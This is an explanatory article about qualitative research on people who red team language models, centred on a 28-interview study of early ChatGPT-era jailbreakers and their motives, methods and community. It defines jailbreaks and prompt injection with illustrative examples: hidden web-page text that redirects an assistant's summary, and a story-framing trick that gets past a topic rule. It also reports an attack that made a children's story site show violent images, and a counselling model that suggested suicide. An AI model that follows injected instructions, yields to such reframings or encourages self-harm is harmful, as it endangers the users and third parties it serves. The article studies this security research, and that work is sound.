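# Qualitative studies of people who red team large language models

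## What red teaming a language model means, and how researchers study the people who do it

A large language model (LLM) is a program, trained on large amounts of text, that answers written input with generated text. ChatGPT, which OpenAI launched in November 2022, is the best-known product of this kind. Developers train these models to refuse certain requests, such as those for bomb-making instructions. Red teaming a language model means trying to make it produce output its makers did not want, to learn where its limits are. Some people do this for a salary or a research paper, and others do it in their free time for fun. Since late 2022, a few researchers have interviewed, surveyed and observed them.

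### From war games to chatbots

The term "red team" comes from military exercises in which some of your own people play the enemy, so that you find the weaknesses in your plan before a real enemy does. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces the term to *Kriegsspiel*, a tabletop war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, with blue pieces for the Prussian forces and red pieces for the enemy. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge* (Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues, 2024) credits the US military with the term and attributes the red to the Soviet Union. The two accounts are compatible, because the RAND Corporation, a research institute that ran Cold War simulations for the US government, used the same two colours.

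Military usage has since broadened. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Red Teaming Handbook* (2021) defines red teaming as "the independent application of a range of structured, creative and critical thinking techniques" to help someone reach a better-informed decision or make a more robust product. This definition doesn't require anyone to play an enemy. The handbook calls a team that takes on an adversary's viewpoint a "red cell", and warns that people often confuse the two. Most of what people in computing call red teaming is closer to the work of a red cell.

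In information security, according to Majumdar and colleagues, the US National Security Agency pioneered red teams in the 1980s to assess the security of classified systems, and by the 1990s organisations were hiring "tiger teams" of specialists to do much the same job. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) glossary defines a red team as a group of people "authorized and organized" to imitate the attacks that a real adversary could mount on an organisation. Without permission, the same acts would be a break-in. The team's purpose is to show what a successful attack would do and what works for the defenders, the "blue team".

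Machine learning was the last field to borrow the term "red teaming" and uses it the most loosely. *Summon a Demon and Bind It* (Inie, Stray and Derczynski, 2023), the central study in this literature, draws on 28 interviews. It describes LLM red teaming as the semi-structured use of different techniques to "purposefully generate adversarial content", along with sharing the results with peers to benefit model development and public knowledge. This definition doesn't require permission or an employer. Majumdar and colleagues give a stricter working definition of AI red teaming as structured testing for flaws, typically in a controlled environment and with the developer's collaboration. A teenager posting screenshots on Reddit could meet only the first definition. Gillespie and colleagues call the meaning "fuzzy" and point out that even the spelling is unsettled. People also still dispute whether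 the activity is security testing.

### Why ordinary language was enough

People have long pushed against the limits of computers, but it used to take skill. The worm that brought down the early internet in 1988 exploited a loophole in a Unix mail program. The term "jailbreaking" comes from early iPhone owners, who needed specialised knowledge to change their phone's background image or install pirated software. Long before ChatGPT, researchers had shown that they could make a classifier label an image an ostrich by altering it too slightly for a person to notice, which Inie and colleagues observe also takes a high level of technical skill.

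A chatbot removes that barrier because users control it with words. They can type a request, see at once whether it worked, and rephrase it, all without writing code. Refusals also work differently from a password check. Grosse and Ebert (2025), in *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents*, explain that a model first learns statistical connections in language, then developers fine-tune it not to output harmful or offensive content, and extra filters may flag what still gets through. Fine-tuning makes a refusal likely, but not certain, for the kinds of request it covered, so a different wording may get a different answer.

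*ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant?* (2026) summarises earlier research that gives two reasons why rewording a request works. First, developers train the model both to carry out tasks capably and to keep within safety limits, and a request can set those aims against each other. Second, safety training may not carry over to areas where the model is highly capable, so a request in an unfamiliar form can get an answer that a plain version would not.

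Large numbers of people have also tried to make these models fail. According to Grosse and Ebert, ChatGPT gained more than 100 million users in its first two months, and people publicly posted the failures of each big company's new model within hours of its release. In 2023, more than 2,000 volunteers at DEF CON, a large hacker conference, tried to get the leading models to produce harmful output. Gillespie and colleagues note that the event was open to novices, even children, with no programming knowledge. Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Don't Listen To Me*, gave 92 people the same task. Those who rated themselves knowledgeable about jailbreaking tended to do better, but people without expertise also succeeded.

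### Jailbreak, prompt injection, system prompt

A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to produce output its training or rules should make it refuse. Prompt injection happens when an application passes untrusted text to a model and the model follows that text as if it were the developer's instruction. People often confuse the two.

In a jailbreak, a user finds a wording that gets a language model to produce something its rules forbid. Suppose a company builds a recipe assistant on top of a language model. Its developer writes a system prompt, which is a set of standing instructions that the model receives before the user's text, telling the assistant to discuss only food. A user who wants help with her car asks for a short story about a chef who explains, between courses, how to change spark plugs, and the assistant writes it.

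A second user asks the same assistant to summarise a pancake recipe from a web page. The page's owner has hidden a line in it instructing any AI system to praise a particular football club. The application passes the whole page to the model, the model follows the hidden instruction, and the summary ends with a tribute to the club. This is a prompt injection. The attacker is the page's owner, who never used the assistant, and the victim is the user who asked for the summary.

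In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, the programmer Simon Willison says he coined the term "prompt injection" after SQL injection, an older attack in which a database executes text from a web form as part of a command. He argues that both attacks have the same underlying fault, which is that trusted and untrusted content are mixed together. Schulhoff (2024), in *Prompt Injection VS Jailbreaking*, attributes prompt injection to model architecture, which cannot distinguish the developer's original instructions from other text. Beginners are not the only people who confuse prompt injection with jailbreaking. Schulhoff, who ran a worldwide competition in attacking language models, admits in the same post that he had long treated jailbreaking as a subset of prompt injection, until an online conversation changed his mind.

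The recipe example also separates the two terms more neatly than the definitions do. *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions*, on maxime.sh, quotes Willison's definition of an injection as combining untrusted *user* input with a developer's trusted prompt, and of a jailbreak as attacking the safety filters built into the model itself. The food rule is in the system prompt, not in the model's training, so on a strict reading the spark-plug story could also count as an injection. Other writers have moved towards defining injection by its use of hidden text. In October 2025, Dane Stuckey, OpenAI's head of security, described it as attackers hiding malicious instructions in websites, emails or other sources, in a statement that Willison (2025) quotes with approval in *Prompt injection*.

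How broadly researchers define "jailbreak" affects whom their data includes. *Ignore All Previous Instructions* (2026) uses the word only for attacks designed to elicit behaviour the model was trained to avoid. Grosse and Ebert count any attempt to overcome a system's built-in limitations, including rewording a request after a refusal. People who do this may never have heard the word, so Grosse and Ebert asked in their questionnaire first about refusals and then about attempts to get round them.

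### How to study an activity like this

Some researchers study what red teamers post online rather than the red teamers themselves. Some have identified 131 jailbreak communities on platforms such as Reddit and Discord, and others have sorted published prompts into categories. A prompt shows what somebody tried, but rarely why they tried it or what they had learned from earlier failures.

Most researchers in this field use semi-structured interviews, in which the interviewer prepares questions but may change their order and wording and follow up on unexpected answers. In *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026) give two reasons for choosing interviews over direct observation. Much of the work is closed to outsiders, since companies treat it as proprietary and academics tend to keep theirs confidential until publication. Observation also shows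 what people do but not the reasons and trade-offs behind it. The drawback of interviews is that people make their past work sound neater than it was. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues tried to limit this by reading each participant's published datasets and papers beforehand and asking about specific decisions in them.

Researchers can't choose interviewees at random, because no register of red teamers exists. Instead they use purposive sampling, which means picking people who are likely to know a lot about the subject. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues searched public repositories for red teaming datasets, listed 107 potential participants, ranked them by downloads, stars and citations, and invited 76, of whom 22 accepted. Some studies add snowball sampling, in which participants suggest or recruit others. For *Organization Matters*, Ren, Cheon and Li (2025) found their first participants in China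 through LinkedIn, X, WeChat and Discord, then asked them to help recruit people from their own networks. Inie and colleagues also combined the two methods. Snowball sampling can reach people who might not answer a stranger's email, but it tends to collect people who know one another.

In thematic analysis, researchers label passages of the transcripts with "codes" and group the codes into themes. Two researchers on Alvarado Garcia's team each coded a few interviews alone, then compared their codes, debated the differences and agreed on a single list, which they applied to the remaining transcripts. They ended with 47 detailed codes under 21 broader ones. Yu and colleagues applied the same method to recorded jailbreaking attempts instead of interviews.

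Grounded theory, usually credited to the sociologists Barney Glaser and Anselm Strauss and their 1967 book, uses similar labelling for a more ambitious purpose. It aims to build a theory of an activity from the data, while a conventional study tests a theory stated beforehand. Researchers start analysing with the first interview, use what they find to shape the questions for the next, and keep comparing new passages with the categories found so far. The result should be a central category with the others arranged around it, which explains how the parts of the activity relate as well as listing them. This suits a subject that nobody has yet described, such as jailbreaking in December 2022.

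Researchers in both traditions often stop at saturation, when further material adds little to their existing categories. For *Taming Toxic Talk* (2026), a study of chatbots that intervene with people who post toxic comments, two researchers read 150 conversations, built a shared list of codes and refined it until they judged the data saturated, at six themes. Saturation is a judgement, and it holds only for the sort of person in the sample. If a study recruits twenty friends of friends and they stop saying anything new, someone outside that circle still might.

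### What interviews can and cannot establish

A good qualitative study can identify some of the kinds of people who red team language models, along with some of their reasons and methods. A single clear case is enough to show that a motive exists. Interviews are also a good way to discover reasons that researchers would not have thought to ask about.

Interview studies cannot show how common anything is. Only three of Alvarado Garcia and colleagues' 22 participants (14%) came from industry, yet companies were involved, alone or with academics, in 53 of the 107 datasets and repositories on the researchers' original list. The 14% mostly reflects who had the time and permission to talk. Any count within an interview study has the same limit. If most participants mention curiosity, that doesn't show that most red teamers are curious. A group's absence from the sample is even weaker evidence.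 Someone who uses jailbreaks for fraud has little reason to accept an invitation to a recorded call, so a sample without criminals is almost no help in estimating how many there are.

Measuring how common something is takes a survey with a proper sample. Grosse and Ebert screened 3,270 UK adults, representative by age, gender and ethnicity, and analysed the answers of 906 who used a chatbot at least weekly. But a survey can miss motives its designers haven't thought of. Grosse and Ebert started with two possible motives for jailbreaking, and their pilot testers suggested a third, testing boundaries. An experiment like Yu and colleagues' lets researchers compare novices with experienced people on equal terms, but it provides little evidence about motive, because the researchers chose the task and paid everyone with a gift card.

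Five studies went to the people themselves in one of these ways.

| Study | Year | Participants | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inie and colleagues | 2023 (journal version 2025) | 28 people who attack language models | Interviews, grounded theory |
| Yu and colleagues | 2024 | 92 people, half of them self-rated novices | Experiment with a set task, survey, thematic analysis |
| Grosse and Ebert | 2025 | 906 UK adults who use chatbots weekly | Questionnaire survey |
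| Ren and colleagues | 2025 | 17 red teamers and people in related jobs in China | Semi-structured interviews |
| Alvarado Garcia and colleagues | 2026 | 22 people who create or reuse red teaming datasets | Semi-structured interviews, thematic analysis |

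## How the 28-interview study was carried out

In December 2022, a few weeks after ChatGPT came out, Nanna Inie and Leon Derczynski, computer scientists at the IT University of Copenhagen, began interviewing people who attacked language models in public. According to the university's news page (ITU, 2025), the study grew out of Derczynski's fascination with people who treated the new models aggressively to see how they would behave "under attack". Inie and Derczynski finished all 28 interviews by the end of January 2023. Jonathan Stray of the University of California, Berkeley, joined them later as a third author.

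### Research questions and publication history

Inie and colleagues started without a single name for what they were studying. In their first preprint, they asked how people define and practise "language model red teaming/adversarial prompt engineering/jailbreaking". Their second question was how people make sense of this activity and why they do it. The journal version has three questions instead: how to define the activity, what people's motivations and goals are, and which strategies and techniques they use.

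The interviews are the same in both versions, so the researchers settled the wording of the three questions after conducting them. This is normal in grounded theory, but it helps explain why the questions match the findings so closely.

Inie and colleagues posted the preprint on 10 November 2023 and revised it three days later and again on 10 December 2024. The peer-reviewed article appeared in PLOS ONE on 15 January 2025, two years after the last interview. By then they had dropped "in the Wild" from the title and described the attacks as having "non-malicious intent" instead of calling them "vanilla".

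### Finding 28 people

Inie and colleagues first contacted the people most active in discussing and demonstrating jailbreaking in the busiest Slack, Discord and Twitter groups. At the end of each interview, they asked the participant who else might be interesting to talk to. They stopped at 28 interviews because new ones were adding little to their categories. They also note that few people were posting openly about jailbreaking at the time. One participant estimated the whole scene at "maybe at most like a dozen people on Twitter".

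If that guess was roughly right, the 28 interviews covered a good part of the scene. But saturation is also easier to reach in a small scene, because its members learn from one another. The same participant described group chats where people adopt each other's ideas.

The researchers asked for the first digit of each person's age, along with gender, occupation and education. Their participant table gives these totals:

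| | Participants (of 28) |
|---|---|
| Age | teens 1, twenties 6, thirties 13, forties 5, fifties 2, not given 1 |
| Gender | male 24, female 2, "not male" 1, not given 1 |
| Highest education | doctorate 8, master's or other graduate degree 6, bachelor's degree or college 9, high school 2, community college dropout 1, self-taught 1, not given 1 |

Half of the interviewees had a postgraduate degree. Most had job titles in software or research, such as machine learning engineer, associate professor, penetration tester (someone paid to break into computer systems) and "staff prompt engineer". The others included an artist, a game designer, someone who did inventory at a cannabis farm and someone who wasn't working. Their employers included Microsoft, Google, two AI companies (Scale AI and Robust Intelligence) and four universities.

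Inie and colleagues list jobs and employers separately from the participant numbers, because matching them would have identified people. As a result, readers can't tell whether a remark by, say, participant 14 comes from a security professional or a hobbyist.

### What happened in an interview

The interviews took place by video call and produced 1,603 minutes of recordings, or about 57 minutes per person. They were slightly less structured than usual semi-structured interviews. The interviewers began by saying that they were looking at how people generate undesirable output from language models. But they explained the aims of the study only in a debriefing at the end, which often led to further discussion.

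Inie and colleagues printed their full list of questions in the preprint. They asked participants what they called the activity, then used that name for the rest of the conversation. They asked for an example and its purpose, what a success looked like, and what the participant did when an input failed. They also asked participants to imagine a toolbox and describe the tools in it, then to suppose that none of them worked and describe what intuitions were left.

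The researchers added live demonstrations after the first interview, when they realised that a concrete example on the screen would make the conversation less vague. They began asking participants to share their screens and attack a model while the interviewer watched. The interviewer would name a misbehaviour, such as giving misinformation or leaking a personal address, and ask the participant to try to make the model do it. While typing, the participant explained what they were thinking and what output they hoped for. Psychologists call this the think-aloud method, and use it to learn what people know but wouldn't think to mention.

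The demonstrations partly solve the problem of participants tidying up their past work in interviews, because the interviewer can see failed attempts on the shared screen. They are weaker evidence of what people do when nobody is watching, because the interviewer suggested the target.

### From 265 tags to one model

The researchers transcribed the recordings with Whisper, OpenAI's speech recognition software, and then analysed the text by hand. They began with open coding, in which researchers tag whatever looks relevant without a fixed list of labels. They did this in four rounds:

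- **Round A:** Inie and Derczynski read and tagged three interviews together. They then invited one of those three interviewees to join them as a coder, because they thought his knowledge of "certain societal perspectives" would be valuable.
- **Round B:** The three coders divided ten more interviews between them and worked alone.
- **Round C:** They tagged two interviews together, discussed their differences and wrote descriptions of many of the tags.
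- **Round D:** Inie tagged the remaining 13 interviews on her own.

Inie and colleagues applied 265 different tags to more than 2,000 highlighted passages. They call the tags "messy", and the full list fits that description, with tags as different as "strategy: distraction", "goal: no goal", "metaphor: cooking" and "irrelevant souvenir quotes".

The researchers then did axial coding, which means grouping the tags and working out how the groups relate. They sorted the 265 tags into 16 categories, such as motivation, community and concerns, plus a group of leftovers. In the last stage, selective coding, they went back through the interviews and decided what belonged in the final theory. They left out a lot, including most of what participants had said about using models for ordinary purposes, such as finding the perfect recipe for crunchy sweet potato fries.

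The final model has five parts. One is the core phenomenon, the activity that the theory explains, which here is LLM red teaming. Nobody had defined it yet, so the researchers described it with five characteristics: it seeks limits, is non-malicious, is manual, is a team effort, and takes an "alchemist mindset", meaning a willingness to mix things without knowing why they work.

Of the other four parts, causal conditions are the motivations and goals that lead people to red team. Strategies are what people do to the model. Context covers the circumstances that shape those strategies, mainly the online community and how people keep track of their prompts. Consequences are the results of using the strategies.

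A programmer might be curious whether a chatbot will write something its makers have forbidden (causal condition). She has seen someone on Twitter get round a refusal by asking for a story (context), so she writes her own story request (strategy) and posts the result. The developer notices and changes the model so that the request stops working (consequence), and the next person has to find another method. Inie and colleagues report that participants saw attacks stop working from week to week during the study.

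The researchers drew the content of this model from the interviews, but its five parts are standard for this kind of grounded theory and would fit almost any activity. The researchers also chose the name "red teaming" themselves. When they asked participants what they called the activity, six said "prompt engineering" and only four said "red teaming". The researchers rejected the more popular term because "engineering" implies planning and leaves out the adversarial side.

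### Why the study has so few numbers

The study mostly doesn't report how many of the 28 interviewees held a particular view. Inie and colleagues argue that it isn't possible to count meaningfully how many people thought or felt something, or how strongly. They made the argument better in their preprint, where they asked whether one participant who is strongly concerned about the future of society and another who is slightly concerned count as one and a half concerned participants. They later cut that version.

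They also argue that outliers matter as much as averages in a study meant to discover and map an activity. If only one person attacks a model in a certain way, it is still a way of attacking a model. They take this argument from Crabtree, Tolmie and Rouncefield (2013), in *How Many Bloody Examples Do You Want?*, a paper on fieldwork. The title comes from an ethnographer (a researcher who observes people in their own setting) who was angry at having to justify his observations by how many times he had seen something happen. Crabtree and colleagues argue that human activities "contain their own means of generalisation", which can't be reduced to sample size or time in the field. As a rough illustration, you can learn how queueing works from one bus queue, because the people in it already share the rules.

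This is a good argument for leaving out percentages, but it fits activities with settled rules better, because a single case can reveal those rules. Jailbreaking chatbots had fewer of them. It was a few weeks old, and according to the researchers, the people doing it didn't share a name for it.

The researchers use words to give rough counts of participants. "Most" means more than 14, "many" or "several" means 7 to 13, "some" means 4 to 6, and "few" means 2 or 3. They define no word for exactly 14. When they write that most participants red teamed for fun, they mean that at least 15 of the 28 said something to that effect. These counts probably understate how many participants held a view, because the interviewers varied their questions and a participant who never mentioned a motive may still have had it.

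### Who was missing

The researchers approached twelve practitioners who weren't men, and four agreed to an interview. They attribute the gender imbalance partly to whom their sampling method turned up and partly to the preferences of the people they asked. Citing earlier research on programming, they also suggest that women may be less drawn to this kind of open-ended tinkering, and leave the question to future studies. Less interest might explain why they found few women to invite, but not why eight of the twelve declined, since all twelve were already practitioners. The researchers don't report how many men declined, so it's unclear whether eight refusals out of twelve is unusual.

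The argument from single cases is only a partial answer. It supports what the researchers found, because a technique is real even if only a man described it, but it doesn't show that they found everything. If women who red team have other reasons or methods, three or four interviews with women may be too few to discover them, and saturation among two dozen men wouldn't show that they were missing.

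The researchers recruited participants from public discussions, so the study included no one who keeps their jailbreaks to themselves. Almost all the participants were happy to be credited, and the acknowledgements list 26 of the 28 by name or pseudonym, including Simon Willison.

This matters most for the finding that red teaming is non-malicious. In the preprint, Inie and colleagues wrote that they saw no wish to break the law over long, frank conversations. In the journal version, they are more careful, saying that participants had no interest in doing harm "according to themselves" and conceding that people would be unlikely to tell them about illegal activity.

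Their defence is that they were studying the open sharing of jailbreaks, and that someone who hides what they do isn't red teaming. That definition is reasonable, but it means the absence of malice comes largely from how they defined the term and recruited participants, so the interviews are weak evidence for it. The argument from single cases doesn't help, because it can't show that a motive is absent.

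### A participant among the coders

The interviewee who joined the team after Round A was almost certainly Stray. Inie and colleagues thank him among the participants, and their list of contributions credits him with coding but not with interviewing, so one of the 28 interviewees helped interpret what some of the others said.

This is a smaller problem than it sounds, because the other two had already tagged his interview when they invited him. He then took a share of ten interviews and helped with two more, so he probably handled five or six in all, and the contributions list credits Inie alone with the analysis and theory. An insider can also catch references that an outsider would miss. But he may have found his own group's assumptions too obvious to tag. The researchers explain why they invited him but don't discuss this risk.

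How the researchers divided the rest of the coding probably matters more. Only five of the 28 interviews had more than one coder. Inie tagged nearly half of the 28 alone, and Round B, which covered ten interviews, came before the team had written its tag descriptions. The researchers don't report any measure of how often the coders agreed. This doesn't cast doubt on any particular technique, since a participant either described it or didn't. But other coders could have drawn the lines between categories differently, and the argument from single cases doesn't rule that out.

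### Models from 2022

The participants attacked the models of late 2022, including GPT-3 and the first version of ChatGPT. Inie and colleagues call their findings a "snapshot" and say that many of the techniques they saw no longer work on the most popular models, partly because red teamers shared them so openly. Formal red teams for language models "barely existed" when the interviews took place, so we can't learn much from the sample about the paid work that came later.

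*LLM red teamers* (Dolan, 2025) quotes Inie as accepting that a prompt's exact wording is unlikely to carry over from one model to another. But she argues that people can explain the reasoning behind an attack, and that this reasoning "typically transfer[s] much better". She also says that the theory held up well between the interviews and publication.

In the journal article, Inie and colleagues compare their strategies with several lists of jailbreaking methods that other researchers published in 2023 and 2024, and most of the categories overlap. Some of those researchers used quite different data, such as entries to a hacking competition, so the overlap is a good sign that the categories don't just reflect one social circle on Twitter. But Inie and colleagues go too far when they write that the later lists "only confirm" their findings. The lists date from within about two years of the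 interviews, so they are weak evidence of how well the strategies suit later models. They also classify methods of attack, so they don't test the study's account of why people red team models.

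## Who the interviewees were and why they did it

Inie and colleagues found no agreed name for the activity among their participants. Six said "prompt engineering", four "red teaming", four "prompt injection", three "gaming" and three "hacking". Only two said "jailbreaking", even though screenshots of "jailbreaks" were all over Twitter and Reddit at the time. Participants often gave more than one name, and together they gave at least 18 others. One said "spellcasting", another "alchemy" and another "scrying", which is fortune-telling with a crystal ball. Some used drier terms such as "input testing" and "fairness evaluation".

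One participant, an artist who works under the name feddie xtzeth, answered with a picture called *Promptmancer*. It shows a figure with a black skull for a face, sitting at a table, smoking a cigarette and moving shapes on the wall without touching them. The artist said the work explored "what it feels like to work with these systems". Some other participants also attacked models as part of making art, and treated the model as a new medium.

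"Red teaming" is the researchers' label, and 24 of the 28 people it describes didn't use the term. Inie and colleagues chose it because of the five characteristics in their model: limit-seeking, non-malicious intent, manual work, team effort and an "alchemist mindset".

### What supports the five characteristics

Participant 28 described limit-seeking most clearly. He said that prompt engineering means getting a model to do what you want, and red teaming means getting it to do what you want but its creators don't. None of the participants claimed to use models only for red teaming. They also used them to learn the vocabulary of an unfamiliar subject or talk through a programming problem, and what they learned about a model in ordinary use helped them attack it later. The researchers left most of this ordinary use out of the analysis, so it isn't surprising that the use they did analyze was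 limit-seeking.

The word "manual" in the definition also reflects what Inie and colleagues decided to study. Participants wrote their prompts by hand, and participant 23 said he used "AI red teaming" specifically for the manual process. Automated attacks already existed, but the researchers write that they were interested in people crafting prompts. That was a reasonable focus because attacking a computer system in ordinary sentences was new. *Defining LLM Red Teaming*, a blog post about the study from NVIDIA, where Derczynski also works, keeps "manual" in the definition but adds that automated tools can give human testers useful insight.

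There is better evidence that red teaming is a team effort. Many participants said they took ideas from other people's prompts, and they were careful to give credit. Participant 10 had written a blog post collecting examples of jailbreaks, and he interrupted the interview to make clear that most of them weren't his. But the researchers recruited from busy group chats and asked participants to recommend others, so they were more likely to find people who work together than people who work alone.

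The alchemist mindset is the most interesting of the five, because nothing in the recruitment made it likely. Participant 7 compared red teaming to "hacking at something with a machete". Participant 19 described prompts as spells and models as demons. He said this vocabulary came from group chats where people joked that machine learning was closer to alchemy than to science. He thought the joke was useful because people who keep telling themselves they're throwing things at a wall to see what sticks are less likely to believe their own hype about what the models can do. The study's title seems to come from his account of an attack, in which the first prompts set the scene and "summon" something, and the later ones make it obey.

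In her interview with Dolan, Inie said that more senior interviewees were more likely to talk about magic and demons. Readers can't check this surprising claim, because the researchers didn't match job titles to participant numbers. Some participants described more systematic work. Participant 9, for example, used a spreadsheet to pair each attack on a list with each identity group on another, to see where a model failed most often.

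### Fortresses and cakes

The researchers also tagged the metaphors that participants used, because metaphors can show how people make sense of something they can't see inside. Participants most often described the model as a fortress, with seven of them mentioning walls, guards, barriers, back doors or something similar. The next most common group of metaphors described the model as an object in space, which you can push into a corner or make fall over. Other participants talked about steering the model like a vehicle, bending it like a material or invoking it like a god.

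A few interviewees talked about the model as if it were a captive or a servant. One spoke of subjugating the models and later in the interview asked not to stand out as "the guy that said he wanted to subjugate the AIs". The researchers printed both remarks without his participant number.

Participants mentioned walls and guards, which the researchers grouped under the metaphor of a fortress. These groupings involve some judgement. For example, the researchers list participant 28's phrase "boundary crossing" under both the fortress and a metaphor of the model as a landscape. This matters a little because they treat the fortress metaphor as support for the name "red teaming", on the grounds that a red team looks for holes in a fortress.

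Two participants used a baking metaphor, which fits less well with the image of a fortress. Participant 2 first described an "ethics layer" on top of the model, then corrected himself and said that the developers had baked it in. Participant 13 also said that morality was baked in, which would mean there is no wall to get around. The fortress metaphor is reasonable for a separate filter that checks requests or answers, but the baking metaphor better describes fine-tuning, which changes the model itself. Models of the time could have both, so the participants may each have been right about a different part.

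### Motivations

Inie and colleagues define a goal as a future event that someone can work towards and measure, and a motivation as the accumulated experience that makes someone want it. Participant 13, whose motivation was to have fun, described a time when he had fun without reaching his goal. He wanted a fight scene between Tom Bombadil, a character from *The Lord of the Rings*, and Drax, from the Marvel films. When he didn't get one, he asked for a story in which they sit in the woods and discuss their inner feelings, and he found it much more entertaining than a fight.

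The researchers divided motivations into intrinsic ones (interest or enjoyment) and extrinsic ones (a reward or other instrumental reason). They found that most participants were mainly intrinsically motivated and attacked models in their own time.

Participant 7, who had dropped out of community college, is a good example of a hobbyist. He would start by wondering whether a model would do a certain thing, then fall into "a sort of a trance state of trial and error". An hour or two later he would still be at it, on something he hadn't meant to try. But the categories of motive don't sort people into types, because he also had an extrinsic motive. He wanted somebody to hire him to do this, which he called "a banal answer".

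More than three years later, the Greek newspaper ΤΟ ΒΗΜΑ published a similar account in an article about jailbreakers, *Ποιοι είναι οι AI jailbreakers* (2026). David McCarthy, a 34-year-old in San José, California, spends most of his time trying to jailbreak the big companies' models from his flat. He calls it a constant obsession and says he loves it.

Some participants' curiosity was more serious. Participant 27 was trying to work out how the technology would affect him, and participant 13 said he had never encountered anything in such an ethical grey area in his career. But most participants said they did it simply for fun. When asked why, participant 20 seemed puzzled and replied, "Does it need a purpose?"

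Many participants also worried about what would happen if nobody attacked these models in public. Participant 9 hoped to help set good precedents in a field that had few. Participant 10 didn't want Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, or anyone else to believe that the company had its models under control, and he wanted people to see how quickly the safeguards failed against a clever opponent.

Inie and colleagues count these concerns as intrinsic, along with curiosity and fun. This is doubtful by their own definition, because someone who attacks a model to change what people believe about it is doing it for a result, whether or not they enjoy it. The finding that most participants were intrinsically motivated therefore covers both people who enjoyed the work and people who thought somebody had to do it. Most participants did mention fun, so the general finding probably still holds.

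### Pay, careers and an audience

Some participants worked on a company's red team, and others were researchers in security, safety or language processing. One of the professionals, quoted without a participant number, said their team began with a systematic framework from academic research. Later systems produced text instead of a number, so the team "went back to square one" and did what everyone on Twitter had been doing for six months. It then had to build new tools.

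Career worries also motivated people who weren't on red teams. Participant 2 said that if he wanted to keep working in natural language processing, he had better understand what was going on, and quickly. Many participants mentioned social credit, either for adding something useful to a discussion or for getting attention. One had asked ChatGPT to rewrite the rap song "Baby Got Back" in the style of *The Canterbury Tales*, and around 100,000 people saw the result. The interviewers asked directly about external motives, which probably brought out some answers that participants wouldn't have volunteered.

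An enthusiast can now end up with paid work. According to ΤΟ ΒΗΜΑ, Valen Tagliabue won HackAPrompt, a jailbreaking competition that 30,000 people entered within a year, and spent much of 2025 working with the AI company Anthropic to explore the limits of its model, Claude. Tagliabue, who studied psychology and cognitive science, says in LiFO's *«Βλέπω ό,τι χειρότερο έχει γεννήσει η ανθρωπότητα»*, another Greek article about jailbreakers, that money isn't his main reason and that he wants the systems to be safer. This may well be true, but most people would tell a journalist the same thing, and the 28 interviewees had a similar incentive to put concern ahead of pay.

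### Games, content and risks

Participants described three kinds of goal. One was to win a game with an objective everyone knew in advance, such as getting the model to suggest crimes, explain how to raise the dead, recommend cannibalism or describe how to turn the world into paper clips. Participant 13 set these challenges for his friends and family.

The forbidden topic is partly there to give players a clear goal, since getting an answer that the model would give anyone doesn't count as winning. A list of such targets can look sinister to an outsider, but some were harmless, such as instructions for raising the dead. Having a definite target also made people more inventive. Participant 10 said that much of the difficulty lay in knowing what you wanted, and that he was full of ideas once someone gave him an actual goal.

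Other participants wanted something to publish, such as a blog post, a tweet or a piece of performance art. Participant 11, who used to do improvised comedy, said that posting a result and responding to the replies were part of the play.

The remaining goal was to discover risks. Professionals had this goal, and so did many people who red teamed in their spare time. They looked for security holes, such as leaked passwords, and for biased, toxic or untrue output. Participant 13 wanted developers to know about prompt injection because it had no fix, and he thought they shouldn't build some applications at all.

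People with different goals also judged the same output differently. Professionals were looking for "failure modes", while hobbyists often wanted the model to obey. A hobbyist who gets a model to write a forbidden poem has succeeded and can stop, but a professional still needs to know what that failure means for the product.

### Which harms they worried about

Participants kept bringing up specific harms, although the interviewers didn't ask about them. Inie and colleagues arranged these harms in a two-way table by whether the person typing meant to produce the harmful outcome and who was immediately affected.

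| | Falls on the person typing | Falls on other people |
|---|---|---|
| **Intended** | Suggestions of self-harm, ideas for crimes, drug recipes, tax evasion, cheating at homework, leaked information | Automated hacking, phone scams, spam and targeted phishing, bullying on social media, injury by a robot that takes instructions in English |
| **Not intended** | Suggestions of self-harm, misinformation and reliance on invented text, violent or pornographic content | Reinforced bias, worse performance for some groups of people |

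Distinguishing intended from unintended harms helps with some cases. Someone who spends twenty messages goading a chatbot into insulting them is unlikely to be very shocked by the insult. Participant 4, by contrast, was testing a model meant to act as a counsellor, and when he told it some ordinary problems, it suggested that he kill himself. But intention doesn't always make a harm less serious. A model that reveals sensitive information after twenty messages is still a danger, because nobody knows when it will do so again.

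The other distinction separates the "actor", who writes the prompt, from the "subject", who is exposed to the result. Participant 13 thought it didn't matter much if someone got a chatbot to say something rude that only they would see, but that it did matter when people tricked chatbots on social media into insulting others. The researchers avoided the word "victim" because a subject may not suffer from the output, as when someone gets help with tax evasion.

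The table works less well for harms that take more than one step. It puts crime ideas and drug recipes in the column for harms to the person typing, because that person receives the text, but the victims of the crime would be other people. Participant 13 also described a website that generated illustrated children's stories. After he explained to some people how prompt injection worked, they attacked the site, and it began showing pictures of beheadings. The attackers intended this, but a child visiting the site would only have asked for a story about a princess, so whether the harm counts as intended depends on whether you consider the attackers or the child.

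The harms participants raised most often were misinformation, automated hacking and the ease of breaking into systems that rely on natural language. Several doubted that offensive language deserved the attention it got. Participant 18 accepted that it mattered commercially, for example in customer support, but was "less convinced" that it mattered in theory. He also thought it was silly for people worried about "murder bots" and people worried about "racist bots" to quarrel, since nobody knew how to solve either problem.

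It isn't clear how widely participants shared this doubt. In their findings, Inie and colleagues attribute it to "several" participants, which on their scale means 7 to 13. In the discussion, they write that "most", which would mean more than 14, were less worried about the harms with the most media coverage than about security problems. The participants were also mainly male technologists, who are less often the target of offensive output, so their views are a poor guide to how much it matters.

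### A loose community with poor records

The participants' community had no central site. People traded prompts on Twitter, Reddit, Discord and Slack, and some prompt injection attacks came from TikTok. Professional red teamers from different employers also shared an invitation-only Slack. Participant 19 compared the group chats to improvised comedy, in which everyone plays with the same idea over and over.

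The community was friendly, at least to its own members. Only participant 10 remembered any negative feedback, and he had received it once. Someone told him that he was making jailbreaks fashionable by publicising them, and that they wished he hadn't written about them.

The scene has also grown since the interviews, when one participant guessed that it consisted of about a dozen people on Twitter. McCarthy's group alone now has almost 9,000 members, according to ΤΟ ΒΗΜΑ.

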